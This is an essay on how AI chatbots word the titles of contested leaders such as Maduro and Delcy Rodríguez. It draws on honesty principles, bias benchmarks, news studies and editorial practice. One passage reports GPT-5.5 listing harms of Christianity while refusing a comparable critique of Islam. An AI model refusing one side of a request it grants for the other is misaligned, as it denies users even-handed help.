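The first premise closely follows Anthropic's wording. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, but for this argument we can treat it as believing whatever it would answer if asked directly and given no reason to answer differently. If a model answers that Maduro lost when asked about the election, but calls him president without a hedge when asked about oil, the two answers at least need reconciling.

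The second premise is weaker than it looks. Linguists say that "President Maduro signed the contract" *presupposes* the title, meaning that it takes the title for granted while asserting something else. Someone who replies "That's false" is denying that he signed, and the negated sentence, "President Maduro did not sign the contract," still presents him as president. If honesty covered only assertions, using the bare title would not be dishonest.

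The third premise assumes one of several meanings of "president". In 2025 Maduro commanded the army and the ministries, so a model that uses the title to mean effective control believes what it writes, and the argument fails. But if most readers will take the title to mean that he won the office fairly, the model has to consider that too, whatever meaning it intends.

The fourth premise is strong for Maduro after 2024, because of the tally sheets. It is weaker for Guaidó in 2019, when constitutional lawyers disagreed and a model's honest estimate might have been uncertain. That uncertainty would still count against an unhedged claim, since a model that gives even odds shouldn't present either side as fact.

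The argument is stronger if it rests on the rule against false impressions instead of on assertion. Under that rule, a model shouldn't lead readers to believe something it thinks is false. If a report about an oil contract calls the signatory "president" without qualification, readers may believe that the signatory had undisputed authority to sign. The model has good reason to think otherwise, so it should hedge the title or state the dispute. This version of the argument rules out fewer sentences than the original. For example, the unqualified title would mislead few readers in a report that Maduro visited a flooded town.

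### Titles that only identify someone

Defenders of the bare title reply that it often serves only to identify the person. Nobody who writes "Dr. Dre" is asserting that the rapper holds a doctorate. Readers understand the title as part of his name, and adding "self-described" would mistake it for a claim about his credentials.

This reply shows that using a title isn't always a claim about who holds an office. It is less convincing for presidents. The title in "Dr. Dre" is acceptable only because no reader is likely to take it literally, but many would take "President Maduro" literally, and some would act on it, for example by buying Venezuelan bonds.

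Writers also seldom need the disputed word to identify a leader. "Nicolás Maduro" already identifies him, and "the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro" helps readers who don't know the name. If a neutral phrase identifies him about as briefly, the need to identify him is a poor reason to use the disputed one. It is a better reason to keep a title that appears in a quotation or in the name of a document.

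### When the user supplies the title

A user's question may already contain the title. Anthropic allows Claude to answer "within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". In Anthropic's example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because everyone knows the answer is about tarot.

By analogy with tarot, a model can answer "What did President Guaidó do in February 2019?" on the question's own terms. The analogy holds if the user evidently knows about the dispute, as an opposition activist would. It fails for a schoolchild who copied the title from a website, because she may not know that someone else also claimed to be president, whereas everybody can see that a tarot question assumes the terms of tarot.

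If the model repeats whichever title each user chooses, it will tell one user about President Maduro and another about President Guaidó. Each answer may suit the person who asked, but the two sides get different accounts of who is president of Venezuela, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's instruction to treat all users the same way. A safer habit is to use the plain name, "Guaidó", and mention the dispute once if the answer depends on it. This avoids both adopting the title and lecturing the user for using it.

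The rules are looser when the model isn't speaking for itself. Anthropic distinguishes a sincere assertion from a *performative* one, which speaker and listener both know is not the speaker's own view. A campaign speech written on request is performative, so the model can write "President Maduro" in it without a hedge. A translation is similar, because the reader wants to know what the original author wrote.

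The table applies these rules to five common requests.

| Request | Title that honesty allows | What would break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Who won Venezuela's 2024 election?" | None needed; give the official claim and the tally sheets | "The result is disputed", with no evidence |
| Summary of a 2025 flood report | "Maduro" or "the Venezuelan leader"; a bare title misleads little | Implying a verdict on the election |
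| Advice on a 2025 contract that Maduro signed | A name, plus a sentence on who rejected his authority | A bare title |
| A question that calls González "president" | "González", with a correction if the answer depends on the title | Silently treating him as the man in office |
| Translation of a ministry statement | The ministry's own title | Adding a hedge the ministry didn't write |

Honesty therefore requires fewer hedges than the strict argument suggests, and sometimes more than a single word.

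### Do models follow the rules?

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but training may not produce that behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) checks models against their developers' own specifications. In its main analysis, the specification, the model being tested and the model judging the answers all come from the same company. *SpecEval* found significant gaps between the specifications and the models' behaviour.

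That arrangement is a fair way to test whether a company meets its own standards, but it can miss loaded words. If a model writes "regime" as a neutral word, a judge from the same company may not flag it. *SpecEval* extends the analysis to judges from other companies, which should help unless all the models learned the same habit from the same newspapers.

### Testing wording with paired prompts

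The audit by Phan and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, is more relevant to titles because it compares how a model words its answers about opposing sides. It uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers used five templates to ask the model to describe or argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, which gave 1,000 paired queries per model.

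Another model, GPT-5.5, then scores the answers in two ways:

- *Sentiment Consistency* compares the two answers in a pair. The judge looks for differences in rhetoric and framing and gives the pair one of three grades: no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- *Helpfulness Consistency* grades each answer on its own as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

Both scores are averages, written as percentages, and higher is better.

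The first score is meant to detect differences in treatment between answers that might each look reasonable alone. For example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular practices and movements.

The judge makes the comparison using a list of 38 techniques in seven groups. The list draws on the framing and epistemological bias that Recasens and colleagues found in Wikipedia edits. Several entries apply directly to contested leaders. One is *connotative charge*, a difference in emotional weight between words for comparable things, such as "the regime" and "the government." Others are scare quotes, verbs such as "claimed," and flattering labels given to only one side's sources.

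*Hedge rate* is also on the list. Phan and colleagues see bias most clearly when a writer heavily hedges the facts that are inconvenient for one side and flatly states the convenient ones. For leaders' titles, we can count hedges per mention. If a model hedges Maduro's title nine times in ten and a comparable ruler's title twice in ten, the gap needs an explanation.

The list is a guide for the judge, not a set of findings. The judge gives each pair one grade covering all the techniques, so a low score doesn't show that a model wrote "regime" more often about one side.

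### Results by model

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after the study's training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
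| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |

Every commercial model scored below 50 percent on Sentiment Consistency without added instructions. Most scored much higher on an older test that Phan and colleagues also ran, which checks whether a model helps both sides or declines both. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90 or 91 percent on that test. A model can agree to help both sides and still describe them differently, so a test of whether it will help would miss most problems with titles.

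The developer's country explains little of the variation in this table. The averages for DeepSeek (Chinese), Mistral (French), and OpenAI and Google (both American) are within 1.2 points of one another, while two models from xAI, also an American company, are almost 20 points apart. But the test covers American disputes, in which the Chinese and French governments have little stake. The same models might compare quite differently on a question about the president of Taiwan.

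The judge, GPT-5.5, is also one of the models under test, so it might score its own phrasing too leniently. Other leading models ranked the systems in the same order as judges, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. This agreement doesn't show that people from either political side would agree with any of the judges.

### Why uniform hedging scores badly

A model that answered every request with the same three caveats and never committed itself would earn full marks for Sentiment Consistency, because its two answers in each pair would match and the judge would find no bias. But each answer would be partially helpful at best. If that grade is worth half marks, the model would score at most 50 percent for helpfulness.

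Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 had a mild version of this effect. It raised the model's Sentiment Consistency by 11.5 points and lowered its Helpfulness Consistency by 11.9. Many answers dropped from fully to partially helpful. Anthropic's November instructions for Opus 5 may work better or worse.

Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to avoid this trade-off. On prompts that test framing, they multiplied two rewards:

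reward = balance × helpfulness

A perfectly balanced answer earns almost nothing if the helpfulness factor is close to zero. If the two rewards had been added instead, the model could have earned the balance reward with noncommittal answers. With about 500 prompts for each goal, both scores rose well above those of every commercial model tested. Part of the gain may reflect the use of the same list of techniques in training and testing, but the trained model also improved from 82 to 98 percent on the older test of willingness.

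The trained model still volunteered hedges or opposing views in 43 percent of cases on that older test, up slightly from 39 percent before training. So an answer with caveats can still be helpful if it does what the user asked.

### How far this applies to leaders' titles

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 pairs come from American and Western politics. None tests which title a model gives a contested leader. One pairs Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump, but it doesn't involve a dispute over who holds an office.

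The prompts are a further obstacle because they are requests for one-sided cases, such as an argument that socialism is bad. A caveat in such an answer can fairly count as a failure to help. But someone who asks who governs Afghanistan wants a fact, and a caveat about recognition may be part of a good answer. A judge built for persuasive writing could mark that answer down.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. If it described Maduro's and González's claims to victory in the same words, it would look consistent but hide the difference in evidence between them. A careful judge could object, since the list of techniques includes false balance, but the scoring mainly rewards answers that match.

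According to Phan and colleagues' summary, Huff and Lucas gave models hypothetical incidents and found that the models called an incident terrorism more readily when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when he was Christian or left-wing. This applies the reversal test to a noun, and the same design would suit a comparison of "president" and "regime". OpenAI's own evaluation of political bias is less suitable because it scores single responses without a paired measure of helpfulness.

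### What journalists found in news answers

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a study of AI answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and rated about 3,000 answers. In this study, DW found Olaf Scholz still listed as chancellor.

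The journalists rated answers for accuracy, sourcing and editorialising. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, so the 45 percent figure is not the share of slanted answers.

The study is useful for examining titles because its questions were about real news and its raters worked in many languages. But the raters assessed whole answers against editorial standards and didn't compare the titles that a model gives to leaders in matching positions. So neither this study nor the American one can show whether chatbots hedge Maduro's title more than they should.

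### A test for leaders' titles

Researchers could apply the reversal test directly to chatbots, but real leaders are rarely similar enough. Juan Orlando Hernández, for example, kept the presidency of Honduras after a 2017 election so irregular that the head of the Organization of American States called for a new one. He resembles Maduro in some ways, but Washington recognised his victory. If a model hedges only Maduro's title, it might be favouring an American ally or responding to the difference in recognition.

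The researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a country. They could write a page of facts about a fictional president who controls the army and whose electoral council won't publish the count. In one version, the United States supports him and Russia supports his rival. The other version swaps the two sponsors and keeps everything else the same, including the number of states that recognise him. If the model writes "president" in one version and "regime leader" in the other, only the sponsors can explain the difference. The test should still include real leaders, because a model's answers may be fair about an invented country but repeat old newspaper phrases about Venezuela.

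Each leader would appear in a direct question about who governs, a story about a flood, a story about a contract, and a question in which the user supplies a title. Each request should be phrased in several ways, since small changes in wording can change models' political answers. The requests should also be made in several languages. Spanish, English, Russian and Chinese would cover much of the dispute over Venezuela, and Dari and Pashto are the obvious choices for Afghanistan. Native speakers would have to match titles such as *encargada* across languages.

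The first measure is the gap in hedging, *h*(A) − *h*(B), where *h*(A) and *h*(B) are the shares of mentions in which the model hedges each leader's title. The second measure is what readers learn. After reading an answer, they would say who commands the army, who recognises the leader and whether he won an election. The second measure is needed because a model that hedged every title would have a gap of zero, a perfect score on the first measure.

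Testing whether a model hedges one leader's title more often than another's takes a fairly large number of answers. If a model hedges one title in 60 percent of answers and the other in 50 percent, 100 independent answers for each leader give the gap a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10. With 400 answers each, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and chance would be unlikely to produce the same gap. Repeated answers to one prompt resemble each other, so a real test would need more prompts as well as more answers.

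Raters from each side would judge whether they could accept the wording as true and what they think it implies. They should not know which model produced it. For the invented countries, researchers can also hide which sponsor the model saw by removing the sponsors' names from the answers. Recruiting raters would be the hardest part. Venezuelans in Miami are easy to reach but mostly oppose the government, and an Afghan in Kabul may not feel free to tell a stranger what he thinks of "de facto authorities".

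## Repeated hedges in long answers: causes, cost to the reader, and remedies

A hedge that works well in one sentence can make a long answer hard to read if the writer repeats it at every mention of the leader. "Whom the electoral council declared winner" is useful at the first mention of Nicolás Maduro. By the eighth, the reader already knows what the council did, and the clause delays the verb.

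### How much room hedges take

Suppose a chatbot compares three contested leaders in a 600-word answer. It mentions each of them eight times and attaches a six-word hedge to every mention. The hedges then take up

3 × 8 × 6 = 144 words,

or 24 percent of the answer. If it explained each leader's position once, in 25 words, and used surnames after that, it would need 3 × 25 = 75 words, or 12.5 percent. The other 69 words could go to whatever the user asked about.

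Explaining a leader's contested status once takes fewer words than repeating a hedge when the number of mentions times the length of the hedge exceeds the length of the explanation. A 25-word explanation saves words from the fifth mention if the hedge is six words long, but only from the 26th if the hedge is a single word such as "acting". Attributive clauses are usually more informative than premodifiers, but repeating them adds many more words. A writer who mentions a leader only twice can keep the clause.

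The share of words taken up by hedges only partly measures their effect on the reader. If all 24 hedges were single words, they would fill only 4 percent of the answer, but the reader would still meet one every 25 words.

### Why hedges multiply

The best-documented cause is that sources use different labels, even for the same person on the same day. Delcy Rodríguez addressed Venezuela's National Assembly on 1 December 2026. The Rio Times' *Venezuela’s Acting Leader Promises Pardons* (2026) called her "acting president" in its text, while the outlet's report on the speech's recovery plan called her "interim president". ABC News' *Delcy Rodríguez says Venezuela will issue pardons in December for protest participants* (2026) called her "acting President", and the headline in Últimas Noticias called her only "the president". An AFP report, Boursorama's *Venezuela : la présidente annonce des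 grâces politiques, veut renégocier la dette extérieure* (2026), called her "president" in its headline and both "interim president" and "leader" in its text, all in French.

A chatbot that took one fact from each report and kept the label that came with it could give the same leader four different labels in one answer. That would explain why labels change within an answer, but it may not explain why there are so many.

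Training is a partly documented cause of repeated hedges. Phan and colleagues report that training a model for balance alone pushes it towards uniform caution, including hedges and both-sides framing. Their finding covers one training method and doesn't show why any particular commercial chatbot repeats itself. Human raters may have a similar effect during training if they penalise a missing hedge more than a repeated one. That seems likely, because an unhedged "President Maduro" can draw an accusation of bias, while few people would complain about an extra "acting".

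The other causes are plausible, but there is less evidence for them. One is that a rule such as "hedge contested titles" applies to each sentence separately. The title is still contested in the ninth sentence, so a writer who follows the rule literally will hedge it again, although the reader saw the hedge in the first.

Hedging one rival creates pressure to hedge the other. A writer might begin with "González, whom the opposition considers the winner". Maduro's name now looks favoured, so the writer adds "whom the electoral council declared winner". A critic points out that the council was loyal to Maduro, so the writer changes it to "the government-controlled electoral council". To be fair, the writer then has to call the tally sheets "opposition-published". The sentence now has four hedges instead of one, and the reader still hasn't reached the news. The writer applied the reversal test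 to each phrase, but a single explanation covering both men would have been enough for the whole text to pass.

Many writers also learn to vary their wording, which is harmless for "said" but confusing for titles. Researchers could test some of these explanations by giving a model the same facts twice, once from sources that all use the same label and once from sources that use different ones. If the model hedged equally often both times, differences between the sources would not explain the number of hedges.

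### What repeated hedges do to a sentence

Modifiers placed before a leader's name make the reader wait to learn whom the sentence is about. In "US-recognised, court-ordered but unelected acting Venezuelan president Delcy Rodríguez", the name comes after seven other words. Combined modifiers can also be ambiguous. "Disputed acting president" could mean that people dispute whether Rodríguez may still act as president, or that they dispute who the real president is.

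Usage guides use the term *false title* for a description placed before a name as if it were a title, as in "convicted bomber Timothy McVeigh". The New York Times' 2015 style manual suggests testing for one by imagining the words in a greeting. Nobody would say "Good morning, Harpsichordist Yagyonak", so "harpsichordist" isn't a title. By the same test, adding "disputed" turns a real title into a false one, because people would say "Good morning, President Rodríguez" but not "Good morning, Disputed President Rodríguez".

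News organizations disagree about false titles. The New York Times tries to avoid them, while the BBC advised in its style guide in 2018 that they can save "unnecessary clutter". This is true of short ones, such as "opposition leader". The linguist Charles Meyer studied newspapers from several countries and found that false titles tend to be short and seldom have a phrase after the noun. He connected this with the principle of *end-weight*, that longer, more complex parts of a sentence are better placed near its end.

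Meyer also found that false titles of more than five words were much more common in New Zealand and Philippine newspapers than in American and British ones, so how long a false title can get depends partly on local habit. He studied what newspapers print rather than how easily people read it, so his results can't give a writer an exact limit.

A false title can also omit an article that the reader needs. Roy Reed, a journalism professor, complained in 1987 that "right-wing spokesman Maj. Roberto D'Aubuisson" didn't show whether D'Aubuisson was the Salvadoran right's only spokesman or one of many. "Opposition leader" has the same problem in Venezuela, where it could describe Edmundo González or María Corina Machado. "An opposition leader" or "the opposition's 2024 candidate" is clearer.

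Attributive clauses put the name first but delay the verb. In "Maduro, whom the electoral council declared winner of the 2024 election without publishing results by polling station, signed the contract", 16 words separate the subject from its verb. A reader can manage one such interruption, but if the next sentence does the same with González, the reader has to follow two sentences interrupted by election details to learn about a contract.

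Changing the label can make one person look like two. Someone who combined the two Rio Times reports could write that Venezuela's interim president presented a recovery plan and its acting leader promised pardons. A reader new to the subject would reasonably assume that these were two people. The mistake is especially easy in Venezuela's case because Delcy Rodríguez's brother Jorge is president of the National Assembly, so "President Rodríguez" could be either of them.

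### How readers judge hedged AI text

Experiments on AI systems suggest that hedges work best when they are selective. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system over a series of turns and could accept or reject its output. In one condition, researchers added hedges only to the 36 turns on which the system was wrong. People accepted 34 percent of those turns, compared with 59 percent without hedges, and rated the system's confidence 50 points lower. Acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedges, went from 79 to 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

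Another condition used the system's own measure of uncertainty to place the hedges, which appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the wrong turns that had hedges and by about 18 points on correct turns. Neither drop was statistically significant, and people were no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones than without hedges.

Hedging every mention of a leader resembles the second condition, because the hedge appears whether or not the sentence gives any reason for doubt. If "acting" precedes Rodríguez's name in sentences about an earthquake, a flight to Turkey and a debt deal, readers get no sign that her authority matters most for the debt deal. The comparison is loose because the hedges in the experiment expressed doubt about the system's own answers, while "acting" describes Rodríguez's position.

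Readers may confuse those two kinds of hedge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of the reasoning that AI models show to users, randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone to explanations with and without errors. The hedged versions used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", and the confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt". The study cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered readers' trust and confident wording raised it, even when the answer was wrong. If title hedges have the same effect, a chatbot that writes "disputed" eight times may seem unsure who governs Venezuela, when it is sure and is only reporting that others object.

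The researchers also checked that changing the tone didn't change the length of the text. A study of repeated title hedges would need a similar check, because readers might dislike a heavily hedged answer for being long rather than for sounding doubtful. It could compare an answer with a hedge at every mention, an answer with one explanation, and an answer padded with neutral detail to the length of the first. It could then ask readers who governs the country and who disputes it.

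### The same news, with and without repeated hedges

The following invented passage has a hedge at every mention of the three people who have claimed or exercised the Venezuelan presidency since 2024. Italics mark the hedges and any titles within them.

> Delcy Rodríguez, *whom the Supreme Court ordered to act as president*, promised on 1 December to pardon some prisoners. *Acting president* Rodríguez, *whose mandate critics say has expired*, gave no names. American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, *whom the electoral council declared winner in 2024*, in January. Edmundo González, *whom the opposition calls the winner of that election*, returned to Caracas on 3 December. *Opposition-recognised president-elect* González had spent two years in exile in Spain. *Officially declared winner* Maduro had made Rodríguez, *the court-ordered acting president*, his vice-president in 2018. *Disputed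 acting president* Rodríguez has promised elections but set no date. Rodríguez, *acting as president under the court's order*, also wants a deal with the country's foreign creditors.

Hedges take up 53 of the passage's 118 words (45 percent), or about six words for each of the nine times it names one of the three people. Every hedge is defensible on its own, but together they introduce anachronisms. The sentence about 2018 describes Maduro by an election held in 2024 and Rodríguez by a court order from 2026.

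A rewrite can put the dispute first:

> Delcy Rodríguez, Nicolás Maduro's vice-president since 2018, has governed Venezuela since January 2026, when American forces captured him and the Supreme Court ordered her to act as president. Critics say her mandate expired in July. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner of the 2024 election without publishing detailed results, but the opposition's tally sheets show that Edmundo González won. On 1 December Rodríguez promised to pardon some prisoners but gave no names. She has promised elections but set no date, and wants a deal with the country's foreign creditors. González returned to Caracas on 3 December after two years in exile in Spain.

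This version has 105 words, of which 43 deal with the court's order, the mandate and the election. The saving is modest because the passage is short and because readers now also learn when critics think the mandate expired, that the council withheld the detailed results and that tally sheets contradict the council. The saving would be larger in a longer answer, since ten more mentions would add about 60 words of hedging to the original and none to the rewrite.

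Later sentences in the rewrite rely on the opening explanation, so it has to be right. It needs a date and the parties to the dispute. "Since January 2026" is safer than an exact day because Último Segundo's *Após captura de Maduro, Delcy Rodríguez toma posse na Venezuela* (2026) relayed a report that Rodríguez was sworn in privately on 3 January, two days before her public oath. "Critics" is the weakest word in the explanation. A longer article should identify them as the jurists and trade unions who objected when the 180 days ran out.

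### Verbs and fixed labels

The first sentence of the rewrite uses "has governed" instead of a title. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026) similarly reports that Rodríguez "has governed since then as acting president". The verb describes what she does, and its tense shows when. If she leaves office, a writer can change "has governed since" to "governed from" and add the final date without deciding which title she held.

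Different claimants need different verbs. It is accurate to write that González "says he won the 2024 election", but not that he "governs", because he controls no ministry. If a person's power is limited, the sentence can state the limits. In its report on the December speech, AFP says that Rodríguez governs under strong pressure from the United States, which is more informative than another adjective before her name.

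Once the writer has explained the dispute over the title, a surname is usually enough. The AFP report mostly uses "Mme Rodriguez", and a French reader is unlikely to take that as a position on her mandate. Writers should treat her rivals the same way, since "President Rodríguez" beside a plain "González" would again seem to take a side.

A surname alone is ambiguous when two people in an article share it. The Rio Times article about the ruling party's pledge is mainly about Jorge Rodríguez, so it calls him "Rodríguez" and his sister "the acting president." This short label works well because it identifies her. The writer should use it to the end and not switch to "interim" because it sounds better.

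A report can state a hedge in full at first mention and omit it afterwards. For example, it can introduce "the Taliban, who govern Afghanistan but whom only Russia recognises" and write "the Taliban" from then on. The EU Publications Office (2026) gives similar advice for abbreviations, telling writers to spell out a term at first use and put the abbreviation after it in brackets. Readers then accept the short form because they have seen the full one.

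### A table for several claimants

When three or more people claim an office, a writer using prose has to keep returning to each of them. A table can state each claim once and keep the hedges out of the surrounding text.

| Person | Who has called this person president | Basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro | Himself; Rodríguez, who called him "legitimate" president in February 2026 | The electoral council's 2024 announcement | Out of power since his capture in January |
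| González | Himself; Machado, who wanted him to take office at once in January 2026 | The opposition's tally sheets | Back in Caracas, without control of the state |
| Rodríguez | The Supreme Court, as acting president; the information ministry, without "acting", from July | The court's order of January 2026 | Governing; no election date set |

The table also holds details that would be awkward as hedges. In Perfil's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero sin fecha*, Rodríguez, asked who governs, says that she is in charge of the presidency but still considers Maduro the legitimate president. A short modifier before her name could not convey both claims.

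A table with the same columns for each leader makes uneven treatment easier to notice. If it gave the basis for González's claim but not for Maduro's, a reader would see the blank cell, while the same omission could go unnoticed in prose. A table suits a reference answer better than a short reply, and it is of little use to someone listening to a voice assistant.

### The Kosovo note

The European Union has used a footnote to handle the dispute over Kosovo's status. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and five EU members don't recognise it as a state. In February 2012, Kosovo and Serbia agreed that Kosovo could take part in regional meetings under its own name, marked with an asterisk and a footnote. According to the footnote, the name is "without prejudice to positions on status" and in line with a UN resolution and a court opinion.

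RFE/RL's *Kosovo\*: Its Footnote Is Both A Blessing And A Curse* (2024) says the agreement adds the asterisk to any mention of Kosovo in official documents. In practice, drafters often use it only at the start. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo still dogged by status-neutral asterisk* (2016) found it twice in Kosovo's 2015 association agreement with the EU, on the title page and the page after it, followed by 425 mentions of plain "Kosovo". Writing out the 26-word footnote at all 427 mentions would have taken more than 11,000 words.

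The European Commission's *Kosovo\* 2025 Report* (2025) also has the asterisk and footnote on its title page, and its introduction then uses plain "Kosovo". The report can discuss courts, elections and corruption without reopening the question of statehood in each sentence. The *Evaluation of EU Cooperation with Kosovo (2016-2023)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also puts the note before the text.

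Analysts told RFE/RL that the arrangement let governments and organisations work with Kosovo without recognising it, and made the association agreement easier to sign. Both Kosovo and Serbia had accepted the wording, which is unusual for a hedge.

Kosovo's officials still soon came to dislike the footnote. One foreign ministry official told Prishtina Insight that it was "becoming a bother". At a youth conference during a 2016 summit in Paris, Kosovo's minister was the only one with an asterisk beside his country's name. The footnote is neutral, but putting an asterisk on only one country's name makes that country look less legitimate than the others.

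EU institutions no longer agree on whether to put an asterisk after Kosovo's name. Pavković (2023), in *The vanishing asterisk*, traces the European Parliament's move away from it to a 2015 resolution and finds that practice elsewhere varies, apparently depending on who chaired a committee or drafted its minutes. The EU's Committee of the Regions also dropped the asterisk and its footnote in March 2026, according to Telegrafi's *EU Committee of the Regions removes Kosovo's footnote*. A researcher told RFE/RL that countries that don't recognise Kosovo, such as Spain, always use the note. Once some institutions have dropped a hedge, keeping it starts to look like a statement of policy.

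Notes about leaders are most useful in lists, tables and captions. A table of heads of state could put an asterisk after Rodríguez's name and explain below that a court made her acting president and critics say her mandate has expired. Every other contested leader in the table would need a note too. In ordinary prose, a sentence gives the same information without sending the reader to the bottom of the page, and many chatbot answers have no obvious place for a note.

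### Is “leader” neutral or a demotion?

A writer who wants to avoid "president" often chooses "leader". It is three letters shorter, which helps in headlines, and names no constitutional office. Rodríguez's supporters and opponents can both accept "Venezuela's leader" as a description of who runs the government.

Calling someone a country's leader implies that they are in charge of it, so "Venezuelan leader Edmundo González" would be wrong. "Opposition leader" implies much less, because it refers to leading a movement. An article that calls Rodríguez "the Venezuelan leader" and Machado "the opposition leader" should avoid "the leader" by itself, because it could mean either of them.

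Critics can fairly call "leader" a demotion when another person in the same sentence keeps a title. "President Trump met Venezuelan leader Delcy Rodríguez" gives only Trump an office, so a reader may conclude that the writer rejects Rodríguez's title. "Trump met Rodríguez" treats them alike, provided that the article has already explained her position. The word is not insulting in itself, since newspapers also write "the French leader" for an undisputed president, usually to avoid repeating a name, and nobody takes offence.

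"Acting leader", as in the Rio Times headline, is an odd compromise because "acting" normally qualifies an office, and "leader" isn't one. Rodríguez plainly leads Venezuela's government, whatever her legal position, but the phrase could suggest that someone else is really in charge and will soon return. "Acting president" is more accurate, and "leader" alone is shorter.

### Sentences taken out of context

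People who defend repeated hedges can point out that few people read a text from start to finish. A search engine may display one sentence from the middle of a page. An AI system may retrieve one paragraph and write an answer from it, and people share screenshots. If the explanation appears only in the opening paragraph, people who see only these excerpts will miss it.

The objection is strong against bare titles. If an article explains the dispute once and then writes "President Maduro" 20 times, each of those sentences would appear to endorse his claim to the presidency if someone copied it alone. The objection is weaker against surnames, because a sentence like "González returned to Caracas on 3 December" makes no claim about the presidency and so loses nothing when copied.

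A hedge may also stop being useful when someone copies the sentence without its context. "Disputed acting president Rodríguez" doesn't tell a new reader who disputes what, and "Kosovo*" without its footnote leaves the asterisk unexplained. Pronouns cause more trouble than missing hedges. "She has promised elections but set no date" is useless by itself because the reader can't tell who "she" is. A writer who expects people to quote a sentence should put the name in it.

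One weakness of the rewrite is that "Rodríguez promised to pardon some prisoners" implies that she has the power to pardon them, which depends on her right to act as president. In a brief summary, the paragraph above it supplies this background. An article about whether the pardons are valid should repeat the point, as in "Rodríguez, whose authority to grant pardons depends on her disputed mandate".

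### When to repeat a hedge

To decide whether to repeat a hedge, a writer can ask whether the sentence depends on the disputed authority, as it does in the pardon example. The same test applies to using a hedge in the first place. The repeated hedge should address the power in question. For an oil contract, "whom the United States recognises" may be more relevant than "whom critics call a usurper".

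A hedge also needs repeating when readers may see only part of the text. Prishtina Insight reported that UN agencies in Kosovo put the footnote once on each of their social media pages. Andrew Russell, then head of the UN's development work there, said the agencies needed it where a reference "may not necessarily be perceived as status neutral". Once per page is a sensible rule for text that people read one page at a time. A long report could restate the dispute in one clause at the start of a chapter, and a photo caption needs its own short label because newspapers often reuse captions.

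In a conversation with a chatbot, the earlier explanation is usually still on the screen, so the next answer can use "Rodríguez" without explaining her mandate again. If the user then asks for a press release or a school handout, the chatbot should restate the dispute in it, because the document's readers will not have seen the conversation.

When someone's position changes, the description also needs to change, though often adding a date is enough. An account of Rodríguez's career can call her vice-president in 2018 and acting president from January 2026. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that the US State Department has said she should leave the presidency vacant in 2027, under a roadmap her government is negotiating with the opposition. If she does, an answer that explained her position only once, in the present tense, will be out of date.
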